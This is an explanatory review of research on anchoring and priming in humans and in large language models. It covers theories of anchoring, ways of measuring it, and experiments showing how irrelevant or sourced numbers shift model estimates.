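# Anchoring and semantic priming in language models: how irrelevant numbers and words shift estimates, ratings, prices and moral judgments

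## What are anchoring and priming, and what is known of them in people?

Anchoring occurs when a numerical estimate shifts toward an earlier number, even if that number is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists have documented it in people since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have looked for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Priming is a related, broader effect in which a word or topic makes related words and ideas come more easily afterward.

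For example, in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested six models by asking how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. In one version of the prompt, the question followed a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 64. The other version was identical except that the number was 79. As a control, they asked the question alone.

The number in the added sentence is the anchor. It is an irrelevant anchor because a slot machine carries no information about Gandhi, so shifting an estimate toward its number is an error. If the sentence had quoted a biographer who put Gandhi's age at 79, the anchor would have been informative, and shifting toward it might be good judgment.

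### The wheel of fortune

Most of this research builds on an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, count it among the best known and most typical anchoring studies. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked participants to estimate the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that started from 10 and 45 percent in the group that started from 65. The anchoring index is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the starting numbers, in this case 20 points divided by 55. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

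People can also anchor on a number they calculate themselves. In the same article, Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little for the rest.

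In the wheel experiment, participants make a comparison and then an estimate. A number they are asked to compare against ("higher or lower than this?") is a comparison anchor. An incidental number is present, but participants aren't asked to do anything with it. For example, one study tested whether people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. The slot machine in the Gandhi prompts also supplies an incidental number. Strack and Mussweiler warned that setups that superficially resemble the standard experiment may work through different mechanisms, and the replication results support this warning.

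*The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) pools the raw data of 96 anchoring studies and codes where the anchor came from separately from whether people were asked to compare it with the quantity they were estimating. An anchor can be openly random (the last digits of a phone number), unexplained (was the telephone invented before or after 1830?), relevant (the television dates from 1900, so when did the telephone appear?), or supplied by the people themselves, as when someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest starts from 100°C. By this coding, the wheel of fortune and the slot machine both provide random anchors, but only the wheel of fortune experiment asks for a comparison.

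### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away in steps until they reach a value that seems acceptable. Someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, know that this is too warm, and go lower until a figure sounds right. Because a range of figures would sound right, they stop at the edge nearest the anchor, and their estimate stays too close to it.

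The account does not easily explain why plausible anchors shift estimates. Strack and Mussweiler pointed to a study of a house with a listing price of $74,900, in which anchors between $65,900 and $83,900 shifted people's estimates. These prices were all plausible, so people had no obvious reason to start adjusting.

A more direct test is to hurry people, who should end up nearer the anchor if adjustment takes time. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 898 people in all, preregistered so that the predictions and analysis were fixed before data collection. None showed an effect of time. In one, 180 adults estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length lay above or below a given figure. The high hints produced estimates about 1,567 km longer on average than the low ones, for rivers with the same average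 true length. A two-minute limit on the whole task did not significantly increase that gap. The limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124, but people did not report feeling more rushed, so this study may have been a milder test than its design suggests. Röseler and colleagues would discard the present version of the model, though they still think that some kind of adjustment theory has the best prospects.

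Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility as an explanation of anchoring in 1997. For example, a person asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles considers the possibility that it is that long and looks for facts that fit, such as the north–south extent of the United States. If the anchor were 200 miles, they might think of the length of Louisiana instead. These facts are still easy to recall when the person estimates the river's length, so they pull the estimate toward the anchor. On this view, anchoring is a special case of semantic priming, because the estimate is influenced mainly by the meaning brought to mind and little by the number itself.

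They tested the idea on 32 students in Würzburg. The students first judged, for example, whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres (or 25 metres), and then estimated either its height or its width. If the number alone caused the effect, width estimates should have shifted as much as height estimates. Instead, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the dimension changed. The contrast is large, but it rests on about eight people in each group.

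Later tests have mostly gone against the selective accessibility theory. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found support for one of its predictions, that the comparison should add little when the estimation question already brings the same facts to mind. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran five experiments and did not find the pattern the theory predicts. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* describes a simpler check, in which people made the comparison and then named an example from the target's category. The examples did not follow the anchor. Röseler and his co-authors regard the theory as falsified.

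The most recent of the three accounts treats anchoring as rational. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) asked how a reasoner should estimate a quantity when thinking takes time. The mechanism appears in an earlier paper, *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012), which models estimation as a Markov chain. This procedure starts from some value and moves by small random steps toward the values that the person's knowledge supports. The starting point stops affecting the estimate only after many steps, but the estimate is often good enough to act on sooner. A reasoner who stops early accepts a small bias toward the starting point to save time.

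The 2018 paper derives ten known anchoring phenomena from this model. The model also predicts that people adjust less when time is more valuable and more when mistakes are more serious, which the idea of insufficient adjustment alone does not predict. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, for numbers that people supplied themselves and for numbers that the experimenter gave them. Röseler's group objects that the task differed so much from the usual ones that it is hard to say whether the effect was anchoring. Their own null results on time are also hard to reconcile with the rational account, because less time should mean fewer steps of adjustment.

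There is no settled theory of anchoring, as Röseler and Weber's group noted when they published their dataset. Whichever theory is right, anchors affect judgments more when people are less sure of the value. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, in which anchors moved judgments more as the quantities grew larger and people's sense of them grew vaguer.

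### Priming with words

Semantic priming in the strict sense comes from experiments on word recognition. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2020) describes the standard procedure. A participant sees a word, called the prime, and then a string of letters, called the target, which they either read aloud or judge to be a real word or not. People respond faster to "pilot" after "airplane" than after "table", and the time saved measures how strongly the prime and the target are linked. The Semantic Priming Project, a large public collection of such measurements, covers 768 people and 3,322 sets, each containing a target, a related prime and an unrelated prime.

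In semantic priming experiments, people recognize a word a fraction of a second sooner, but their opinions and estimates don't change. Social psychologists later used "priming" for a far more ambitious idea, that a passing cue can change how people feel or behave. In a 2008 experiment, participants plotted two points on graph paper, and those whose points were far apart afterward described themselves as less close to their families.

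### What has replicated

Comparison anchoring is among the most secure findings in psychology. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), which is large by the usual conventions, and it stayed large after they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The size varies a great deal from study to study, and sampling chance accounts for only about 6 percent of that variation. How the experimenter presents the number evidently matters. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, also distinguish classic estimation tasks, where the effect has held up well, from judgments of preference such as willingness to pay, where results have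 been inconsistent.

The Open Anchoring Quest data, which contain 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people on 412 questions, are consistent with this. They show no difference in the size of the effect between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered studies and the rest. However, they provide no evidence that some people are consistently more prone to anchoring than others from one question to the next.

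The evidence that incidental numbers act as anchors is much weaker. Schley and Weingarten found reduced or null effects for incidental numbers, and weaker effects for random ones. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replication attempts, lists two failed replications of the original work. One was part of Many Labs 2, a project that reran published studies across many samples. The replication found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.30 in the original. The other was *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo, 2020), which found no significant effect of incidental numbers across three studies, although standard comparison anchors had strong effects. Shanks and colleagues concluded that anchoring requires people to think explicitly about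 the anchor.

Word priming is reliable enough that Misra and co-authors could take the human effect as given and use its word pairs as test material. Social priming has a poorer reputation. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012) repeated the graph-paper experiment in *Priming of Social Distance?* and found neither the effect on family closeness nor a companion effect on judgments about food. This is a single case, but it shows that the reliability of word priming is little reason to trust bolder claims that are also called priming.

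The Gandhi prompts include a random number but don't ask for a comparison with it, which is about the weakest form of anchoring known in people. A model whose answers shift a lot in response is therefore not simply reproducing a well-established human habit.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After the question about Gandhi's age, "78" and "79" each get some probability, as do many other continuations. To produce an answer, the software usually samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs.

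Researchers can study anchoring at either stage. Owusu and Feldman compared the probabilities a model gave to nine candidate ages between 64 and 79, with and without the slot machine. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, sampled answers instead, asking a model each question 100 times per condition. Both methods let a model serve as its own control, because it keeps no trace of an earlier anchor in a fresh conversation. Experiments on people can't do this, because a person can't unsee an anchor.

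Three kinds of model recur in this research. A base model is trained only to predict text, using a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests, and most chatbots are instruction-tuned. A reasoning model is also trained to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Owusu and Feldman also tested distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model.

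Huang and colleagues use "semantic priming" for a two-step procedure that starts with a comparison, such as asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. They use "numerical priming" for the slot-machine sentence. The first label is easy to confuse with word priming, as with "airplane" and "pilot", and it implies that Strack and Mussweiler's contested theory explains the procedure's effect. The terms "comparison anchor" and "incidental number" describe what the experimenter did without implying a mechanism.

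Comparisons between models and people call for similar caution. Owusu and Feldman took their 50 questions and anchor values from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset, which includes human answers to the same questions. But they put every number in a sentence about a slot machine, while the people in the dataset were given the numbers in many different ways, often by being asked to compare the answer with the number.

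## How is a shift measured, and when does it count as a bias?

Researchers measure a shift by asking the same question under two or more conditions and comparing the answers. The size they report depends on which conditions they compare and what they divide the difference by, so figures from different studies often can't be compared.

### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, gave psychology its usual method. They asked a calibration group to estimate a set of quantities with no anchor. For each quantity, the 15th percentile of those estimates became the low anchor and the 85th percentile the high one. Other participants then made the usual higher-or-lower comparison with one of the anchors before giving their own estimate. The anchoring index uses the medians of those estimates:

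anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For example, if a quantity's true value is 100 and anchors of 150 and 66.7 produce median estimates of 120 and 90, the index is (120 − 90) ÷ (150 − 66.7), or 0.36. Researchers can also convert each anchored estimate into a percentile of the calibration group's unanchored estimates, so they can pool questions that use different units, such as kilometres and years.

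The index is divided by the gap between the anchors, so extreme anchors tend to make it small. If the anchors had been 1,000 and 10 and the estimates still 120 and 90, the index would be 0.03. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) describes an experiment in which people named selling prices for lotteries after seeing anchors of up to 28 times the lottery's expected value. The anchors still shifted the prices, but the most extreme ones had a smaller effect in proportion to their size.

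A logarithmic version compares ratios instead of differences. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses it for language models:

logarithmic index = [ln(answer after high anchor) − ln(answer after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

In the invented example this gives 0.288 ÷ 0.811, or about 0.35, almost the same as before. The two versions give different results when the anchors are far apart. With anchors of 1,000 and 10 and answers of 200 and 50, the ordinary index is 0.15 and the logarithmic one is 0.30.

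Jhang sets the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. This method is simple, but it doesn't account for how uncertain the quantity is. Gandhi died at 78, so his anchors would be 117 and 52, and hardly anyone lives to 117. For the length of an obscure river, 1.5 times the true value would be believable.

Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the ordinary index, because on a few questions the models' answers moved the wrong way. Chance differences then no longer cancel out, so the average will be above zero even for a model that anchors don't affect. They therefore count a question as anchored only if a significance test finds a difference between the two sets of answers and the index is above 0.4. They put the usual range for people at about 0.4 to 0.6. The invented example, at 0.36, would not count, even though one answer is a third higher than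 the other.

For slot-machine sentences, the same team pairs each answer given with the anchor with one given without it, divides the absolute difference by the unanchored answer, and averages the results. The threshold for counting a shift as a bias is 0.2. Suppose a model answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time, whatever the slot machine shows. Random pairing would still give an average of 0.21, so only the significance test would keep the question from being counted as biased.

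### Scores on a fixed scale

Many tests ask for a rating or a choice from numbered options. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of whether longer reasoning reduces bias, scores these as a share of the scale:

scale score = (treatment mean − control mean) ÷ (number of options − 1)

On an 11-point scale, a shift from 5.0 to 6.6 scores 0.16 (1.6 ÷ 10). Kraishan then reverses the sign where necessary, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction psychologists have found in people.

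This score ignores the distance to the anchor, so it is not an anchoring index. Suppose the 11 options run from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and the anchor is 87 percent. The answer has then moved from 40 to 56 percent, about a third of the way to the anchor. A score of 0.16 can therefore reflect quite a strong pull.

Kraishan's questions come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, who scored the answers differently. They measured how far each of the two answers was from a reference value, then divided the difference between those distances by the larger one. A change in distance from 1 to 2 options therefore gets the same score as a change from 5 to 10, whereas on Kraishan's scale the two changes would score 0.1 and 0.5. Any move away from an answer exactly at the reference value gets the maximum score.

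Researchers must also decide whether to keep the sign when they average shifts. If one question shifts by +0.2 and another by −0.2, the mean signed score is 0 and the mean magnitude is 0.2. The signed mean would hide how easily the model is shifted in both directions. The mean magnitude, however, counts noise as an effect. If a model's answers on an 11-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 options, ten samples per condition will produce an average magnitude of about 0.05 even when there is no effect. Kraishan reports both measures, and the signed scores showed that framing a choice as a gain or a loss shifted the models in the opposite direction from people.

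### Shifts in probability

Where a model's token probabilities are available, researchers can compare whole distributions. Owusu and Feldman scored each of their nine candidate answers by its average log-probability per token, so that longer numbers were not at a disadvantage, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. They then calculated the total variation distance between the distribution without the anchor, P, and the one with it, Q:

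total variation distance = ½ × Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|, added up over all the candidate answers

Suppose a model gives three candidate answers, 70, 75 and 80, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. After a high anchor, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and half their sum is 0.2, so a fifth of the probability has moved to a different answer.

The distance doesn't show direction, since it would still be 0.2 if the same amount of probability had moved down to 70. Owusu and Feldman therefore also checked whether the average answer, weighted by probability, moved toward the anchor. In the example it rises from 75.5 to 77, or about 2 percent. For base models, at least 92 percent of shifts went toward the anchor. For instruction-tuned models, the figure was 78 to 86 percent with high anchors but only 50 to 64 percent with low ones. Chance would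 produce 50 percent, so some of the distance measured after low anchors in instruction-tuned models is probably general disturbance and not anchoring.

Token probabilities avoid sampling noise and can reveal a shift too small to change the most likely answer. If the probability of that answer falls from 60 to 55 percent, the median of 100 sampled answers will probably stay the same. However, the result depends on which candidate answers the researchers list, and a model answering freely might give one that isn't on the list. Sampling is closer to what a user would see. It also suits models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final number depends on the reasoning before it.

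### Controls and questions

Owusu and Feldman's control was the bare question, so their anchored prompts add both a number and an odd sentence around it. A neutral-text control, such as "The slot machine stopped on a row of cherries", would keep the sentence and remove the number. The choice of control could affect their finding that high anchors changed the distributions more than low ones. If the sentence itself raises answers, it will add to the effect of a high anchor and offset part of the effect of a low one.

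The anchoring index avoids this problem by comparing high-anchor with low-anchor answers, since both prompts contain the sentence. But this comparison can't show whether the high anchor raised the answer, the low anchor lowered it, or both. The most informative design has four conditions: high anchor, low anchor, neutral text and no added text. An added passage without numbers often has no high and low versions to compare, so a neutral passage is essential, and some tests of moral judgment include one for this reason.

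The choice of questions matters as much as the controls, because a model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore any anchor. An index near zero on easy questions is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave on hard ones. Huang and colleagues chose questions that the models they tested could not answer, but such a set can become too easy for newer models. Jhang later took 30 of the 50 questions and screened newer models on a separate trial batch. Three of the six configurations, one running GPT-6.1 Sol and two running Gemini 3.8 Flash, knew too many of the answers, so Jhang treated their anchoring results as descriptive only.

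A model can also be certain of a wrong answer, for example by putting 90 percent of its probability on the wrong age. Owusu and Feldman measured certainty as the highest probability the model gave any candidate answer before it saw an anchor, and accuracy as the distance between its average answer and the truth. Removing the questions a model answers correctly would leave in those it gets wrong with certainty, although these answers may be as hard to shift as the correct ones.

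Researchers usually learn more by adding questions than by repeating the same ones. Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models, but the study has only five anchoring questions. Repeated calls measure responses to those five more precisely, but they can't show whether a sixth would behave the same way. Treating every call as independent evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is, so Kraishan averages the results for each question and bases the significance test on the five averages. Jhang follows the same principle with a bootstrap. A computer draws questions at random from the set, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers to each question together, then calculates the average. It does this 5,000 times, and the spread of those averages shows how much the result depends on the particular questions.

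### When is the shift a mistake?

The main objection to anchoring experiments is that the participants may be behaving sensibly. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers mention things for a reason. A participant who is asked whether a river is longer than 3,000 miles may therefore infer that the experimenter chose a figure near the true length. It would then be reasonable for the participant to treat the figure as a hint and move their estimate toward it.

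Chapman and Johnson reply by pointing to experiments with obviously uninformative numbers. In one they cite, people estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat after considering a number made from their own phone number. In two of their own experiments with random anchors, even people who called the anchor uninformative shifted toward it. People who thought it was informative shifted more in one experiment and less in the other. If the whole effect came from people reading the anchor as a hint, those who thought it was informative should have shifted more in both.

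The objection is also partly valid for language models. In ordinary text, a number next to a question is usually relevant to it, and it is reasonable for a model trained to follow requests to use what the user supplies. That justification no longer applies when the prompt attributes the number to a slot machine or a random-number generator.

In Malberg and colleagues' anchoring test, the model plays a manager who must allocate a budget, and the anchored version adds a question such as "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The prompt doesn't say that 87 is random, so a real manager might well take it as a sign of what the company expects. Kraishan, who uses these questions, defines bias as sensitivity to an irrelevant feature and treats the anchor as irrelevant by design, but that assumption is debatable here. Jhang's experiment addresses this problem by attributing the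 same number to a random-number generator in one prompt and to a reliable source in another.

When an anchor is informative, some movement toward it is correct, so a researcher needs to know how much weight it deserved before calling the shift a bias. Chapman and Johnson give the example of someone valuing an inherited antique chair. The price of a similar chair at a local dealer is a good starting point, but the price of a chair signed by its designer is a poor one unless the owner adjusts properly for the missing signature. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people the same information in different orders, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their multiplication problem, because the order should not affect the answer.

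### Judgments without a true answer

A factual question has a correct answer, so researchers can measure how far an anchor moves an estimate separately from how much error it causes. If a model puts Gandhi's age at death at 70, and a slot machine showing 79 moves it to 76, the estimate has become more accurate. The shift still counts as anchoring, because the slot machine's number is irrelevant to Gandhi's age and improved the estimate only by luck.

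Prices, ratings and moral verdicts cannot be checked this way. Nobody can say what a bottle of wine is worth to a particular buyer, or that a budget share of 40 percent is right and 56 percent is wrong. Researchers can only show that the judgment changed when nothing relevant did. They use the control answer as a baseline, but it may be no better than the anchored one. The case for bias therefore depends entirely on the added material being irrelevant. For this reason, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a price that was plainly random.

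The same measures can still apply. In *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998) found similar anchoring in factual estimates and in what people said they would pay. But the result can depend on how researchers ask for the judgment. Chapman and Johnson describe a survey that asked Toronto residents whether they would pay a set amount, either $25 or $200, to clean up some lakes. Those who then estimated the average resident's contribution gave means of $14 and $36, an index of 0.13. Others estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100, and their answers, 24 and 29 percent, showed no anchoring effect.

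Studies of prices sometimes report the correlation between the anchor and the stated price, as *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) does in combining 53 of them. A correlation measures how consistently prices rise with the anchor, not by how much. If each extra dollar in the anchor raised the price by exactly one cent, the correlation would be 1 but the anchoring index would be 0.01.

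For moral verdicts, the added material is often an emotional passage with no number in it. Researchers then can't divide the shift by the gap between two anchors, so they have to measure it with a scale score or a distance between distributions. They also need to predict the direction of the shift, because a passage, unlike a number, does not mark a point on the scale for the answer to move toward.

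## How far do irrelevant numbers move estimates of fact?

Reported anchoring indexes for factual questions range from 0 to about 1. One model can cover almost the whole range, showing no effect of the anchor on questions it can answer and more or less repeating the anchor on questions it can't. An experiment's result therefore depends as much on the questions as on the model.

### Early tests

One of the first tests found no sign of anchoring. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge tested GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for anchoring and other effects known from experiments on people. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

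Lou and Sun got a very different result from three later OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), they added hints to their questions, some worded as facts and others as expert opinions, and compared the answers. They found that anchoring was common and persisted in the stronger models.

This is evidence that hints shift a model's answers, but not that irrelevant numbers do. A figure presented as a fact or an expert's opinion is an informative anchor, and using it is reasonable when the model lacks the answer.

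### The SynAnchors questions

Huang and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, SynAnchors, so that they could put the same set of questions to many models in the same form. Human annotators supplied a few examples, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a larger pool of questions in the same style. The annotators kept questions with checkable answers that common models were unlikely to know. They looked up the true values on the web and gave DeepSeek-R1 feedback until they had enough good questions.

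The final set has 60 questions with comparison anchors and 40 with incidental numbers from a slot machine. One slot-machine prompt says the machine stopped on 114 and asks what a pelican weighs in kilograms. The instructions forbid refusals, so the model has to guess even when it would otherwise say it doesn't know.

The team tested 11 models and measured the share of questions that met its criteria for anchoring. The share ranged from 22 percent for Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to about 61 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model tested. Larger models generally showed less anchoring. On the comparison questions alone, the models' average anchoring indexes ranged from 0.28 to 0.62, compared with the 0.4 to 0.6 that the team gives as typical for people.

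In eight of the 11 models, comparison anchors affected a larger share of questions than slot-machine numbers did. The ratio between the two shares was largest in Qwen3-235B (33 versus 5 percent) and GPT-4o (37 versus 13 percent). In the two smallest models and Falcon3-7B, slot-machine numbers affected the larger share. The criteria for the two kinds of question differ, so the shares aren't strictly comparable, but the overall pattern resembles the one in people, where comparison anchors reliably shift estimates and incidental numbers mostly don't.

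Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of the slot machine to the irrelevance of its numbers. Their design can't confirm this, because the slot-machine prompts both give the number an irrelevant source and leave out the comparison question. A comparison question such as "Is it higher or lower than 2500?" doesn't explain where the 2,500 came from, so a model could take the number for a hint.

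The figures for the smallest models are also less reliable than they look. Huang and colleagues dropped any question with fewer than 30 readable answers in a group, and small models often failed to answer in the required form. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published percentages are consistent only if two of the 60 comparison questions were kept. One of those two and 22 of 36 slot-machine questions counted as anchored, for a total of 23 of 38, or 60.5 percent. This is the highest overall score in the test, and it comes almost entirely from the slot-machine questions.

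The team removed the highest and lowest 15 percent of each model's answers before testing for significance. This makes the answers look more consistent than they were, so small differences pass the test more easily, though the requirement of a minimum effect size limits this problem. DeepSeek-R1, one of the 11 models tested, also helped write the test. It had the second-lowest share of anchored questions, at 25 percent, but the annotators checked that the models didn't already know the answers, which should have reduced any advantage.

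When Jhang screened the 60 comparison questions for reuse, 19 had no factual answer because they concerned things like personal preferences, bargaining or compensation. Jhang rejected three more as ambiguous and two because the stated true value was clearly questionable. That left 36, so two-fifths of the questions behind the comparison scores are of doubtful use for measuring shifts in factual estimates.

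### The same number with two labels

In Jhang's own experiment, each number came with a stated source. Jhang published the plan in October 2026, before collecting the main data, and used 50 questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 newly written. Each question came in five versions. One had no anchor, two had a high or a low number attributed to an unrelated random-number generator, and two had the same numbers attributed to a "reliable reference source". The random-number versions also asked whether the true answer was higher or lower, so they combined a comparison with an openly irrelevant number, as the wheel of fortune did.

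For a river 1,200 km long, the anchors would be 1,800 km and 800 km. If a model can't estimate the length on its own, random numbers shouldn't move its answer (an index of about 0), but it could sensibly adopt the sourced ones (an index of about 1). A model that can recall the length should ignore both, because the "reliable" figures are wrong by design. A model can therefore respond to both sources in the same way simply because it can answer without them.

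The models responded very differently to the random numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, recent commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had small average indexes, as did gpt-oss-120b (0.039), which OpenAI has released for anyone to run. Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model that Jhang ran with reasoning turned off, had an index of about 0.946.

Because these indexes are logarithmic, they can be converted to ratios between answers. The high anchor is 2.25 times the low one. At an index of 0.946, Qwen3-8B's answers after the high anchor were typically about 2.15 times its answers after the low one, while for gpt-oss-120b the ratio was about 1.03. In the river example, Qwen3-8B might answer 1,760 km after the high anchor and 820 km after the low one, and gpt-oss-120b 1,220 km and 1,180 km. Qwen3-8B nearly repeated the number in the prompt, even though it was labeled as random.

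That habit may have done less harm here than it would elsewhere. The prompt said the anchors came from a random-number generator, but Jhang calculated them from the true values, so they were never far off. A model that repeated an anchor would be at most 50 percent too high or a third too low, which on an obscure question could easily be closer than its own guess. Truly random anchors would not help in this way. The shift is still an anchoring effect, because nothing in the prompt gave the model a reason to trust the number.

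Jhang had planned significance tests for the anchoring results, but in the end only two configurations (models with particular settings) had any. Jhang dropped the tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both configurations of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash because they answered too many of the ten trial questions correctly. Jhang used Qwen3-8B only as a descriptive benchmark, without significance tests in any of the study's experiments.

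The tests that were run found no significant effect of random anchors in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b. Jhang points out that this does not show the effect is zero. The only large effect in the experiment, in Qwen3-8B, was never formally tested, although an average so close to 1 over about 50 questions would be unlikely by chance.

### Asking for five estimates

Jhang also ran each prompt in two formats, asking the model for either a single number or five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. Jhang then took the weighted average of the five. This approach comes from research showing that averaging several guesses by the same person can be more accurate than relying on one.

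An answer from another part of the study shows how the format works. Jhang described a man who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a bird notebook, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2 percent. Asked for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with most of the weight on 1 and 2, for an average of 1.925 percent. The format made almost no difference in that case. In the anchoring experiment it made a large difference, but in opposite directions for two models:

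| Model | Index with one estimate | Index with five estimates | Ratio of high-anchor to low-anchor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.338 | from about 2.15 to 1.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 0.197 | from about 1.03 to 1.17 |

With five estimates, the anchoring effect shrank by nearly two-thirds in the model that had anchored heavily, but a moderate effect appeared in a model that had hardly anchored. Jhang did not test either change for significance. A preregistered test of the format on Claude Sonnet 5.5 found no significant difference.

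The averaging itself probably doesn't move the answers. In a later experiment on probability problems and on problems worded positively or negatively, Jhang asked four models for several estimates, with or without weights. Requesting weights raised the average error by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the measure. Averaging the same weighted estimates without their weights changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the request evidently changed the numbers the models wrote down, and the arithmetic afterward hardly mattered. None of those problems contained an anchor, so it is only a plausible guess that the same explanation applies to Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b.

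A model also writes its five estimates in a single reply, where each can depend on the ones before it, so they are more like one guess with a range around it than five separate guesses. Asking gpt-oss-120b for alternatives may have led it to include values near the anchor that it would not have given as its only answer, but Jhang did not identify a cause.

An unusual answer scale may reduce anchoring but make estimates less accurate, so a smaller anchoring effect doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. In a pilot with GPT-4o-mini and only four problems per condition, Jhang added irrelevant anchors to problems about the combined rate in two groups and asked for five estimates. The gap between high-anchor and low-anchor answers was 3.27 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, and 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 13. In a larger preregistered experiment with four other models and no anchors,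 the 0–13 scale increased the average error on probability problems by 7 to 8 points.

### Known and invented quantities

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows that anchoring depends heavily on what the model knows. The experiment used gpt-oss-120b, which barely responded to Jhang's random numbers. On standard general-knowledge questions, its median anchoring index was 0.000. On questions about invented quantities, which no model could have learned, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially gave the anchor as its answer.

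The median effect on general-knowledge answers was zero in all six versions of the experiment, each with at least 150 questions. The prompts gave the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none, and either told it that the task was an anchoring test or did not. On the invented quantities, telling the model about the test slightly increased the effect.

It is debatable whether the second result is a bias. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* treats using the number as arguably rational when the quantity is invented and the prompt contains only one number, because that number is the only evidence available. This is a good defence when the prompt doesn't say where the number came from, but it doesn't cover Qwen3-8B in Jhang's experiment, where the prompt attributed the number to a random-number generator.

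On either reading, gpt-oss-120b switched between ignoring the anchor and adopting it, whereas people typically anchor substantially even when they know something about the answer. Someone who is fairly sure that a river is between 800 and 1,500 km long, for example, will usually move their estimate part of the way towards an anchor. However, the experiment compared very familiar facts with quantities that don't exist, so few of its questions could have shown how the model responds when it has partial knowledge.

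This makes the averages from other experiments ambiguous. An average index of 0.4 could mean that a model's estimate moves 40 percent of the way to the anchor on every question, or that its estimate stays the same on six questions out of ten and matches the anchor on the other four.

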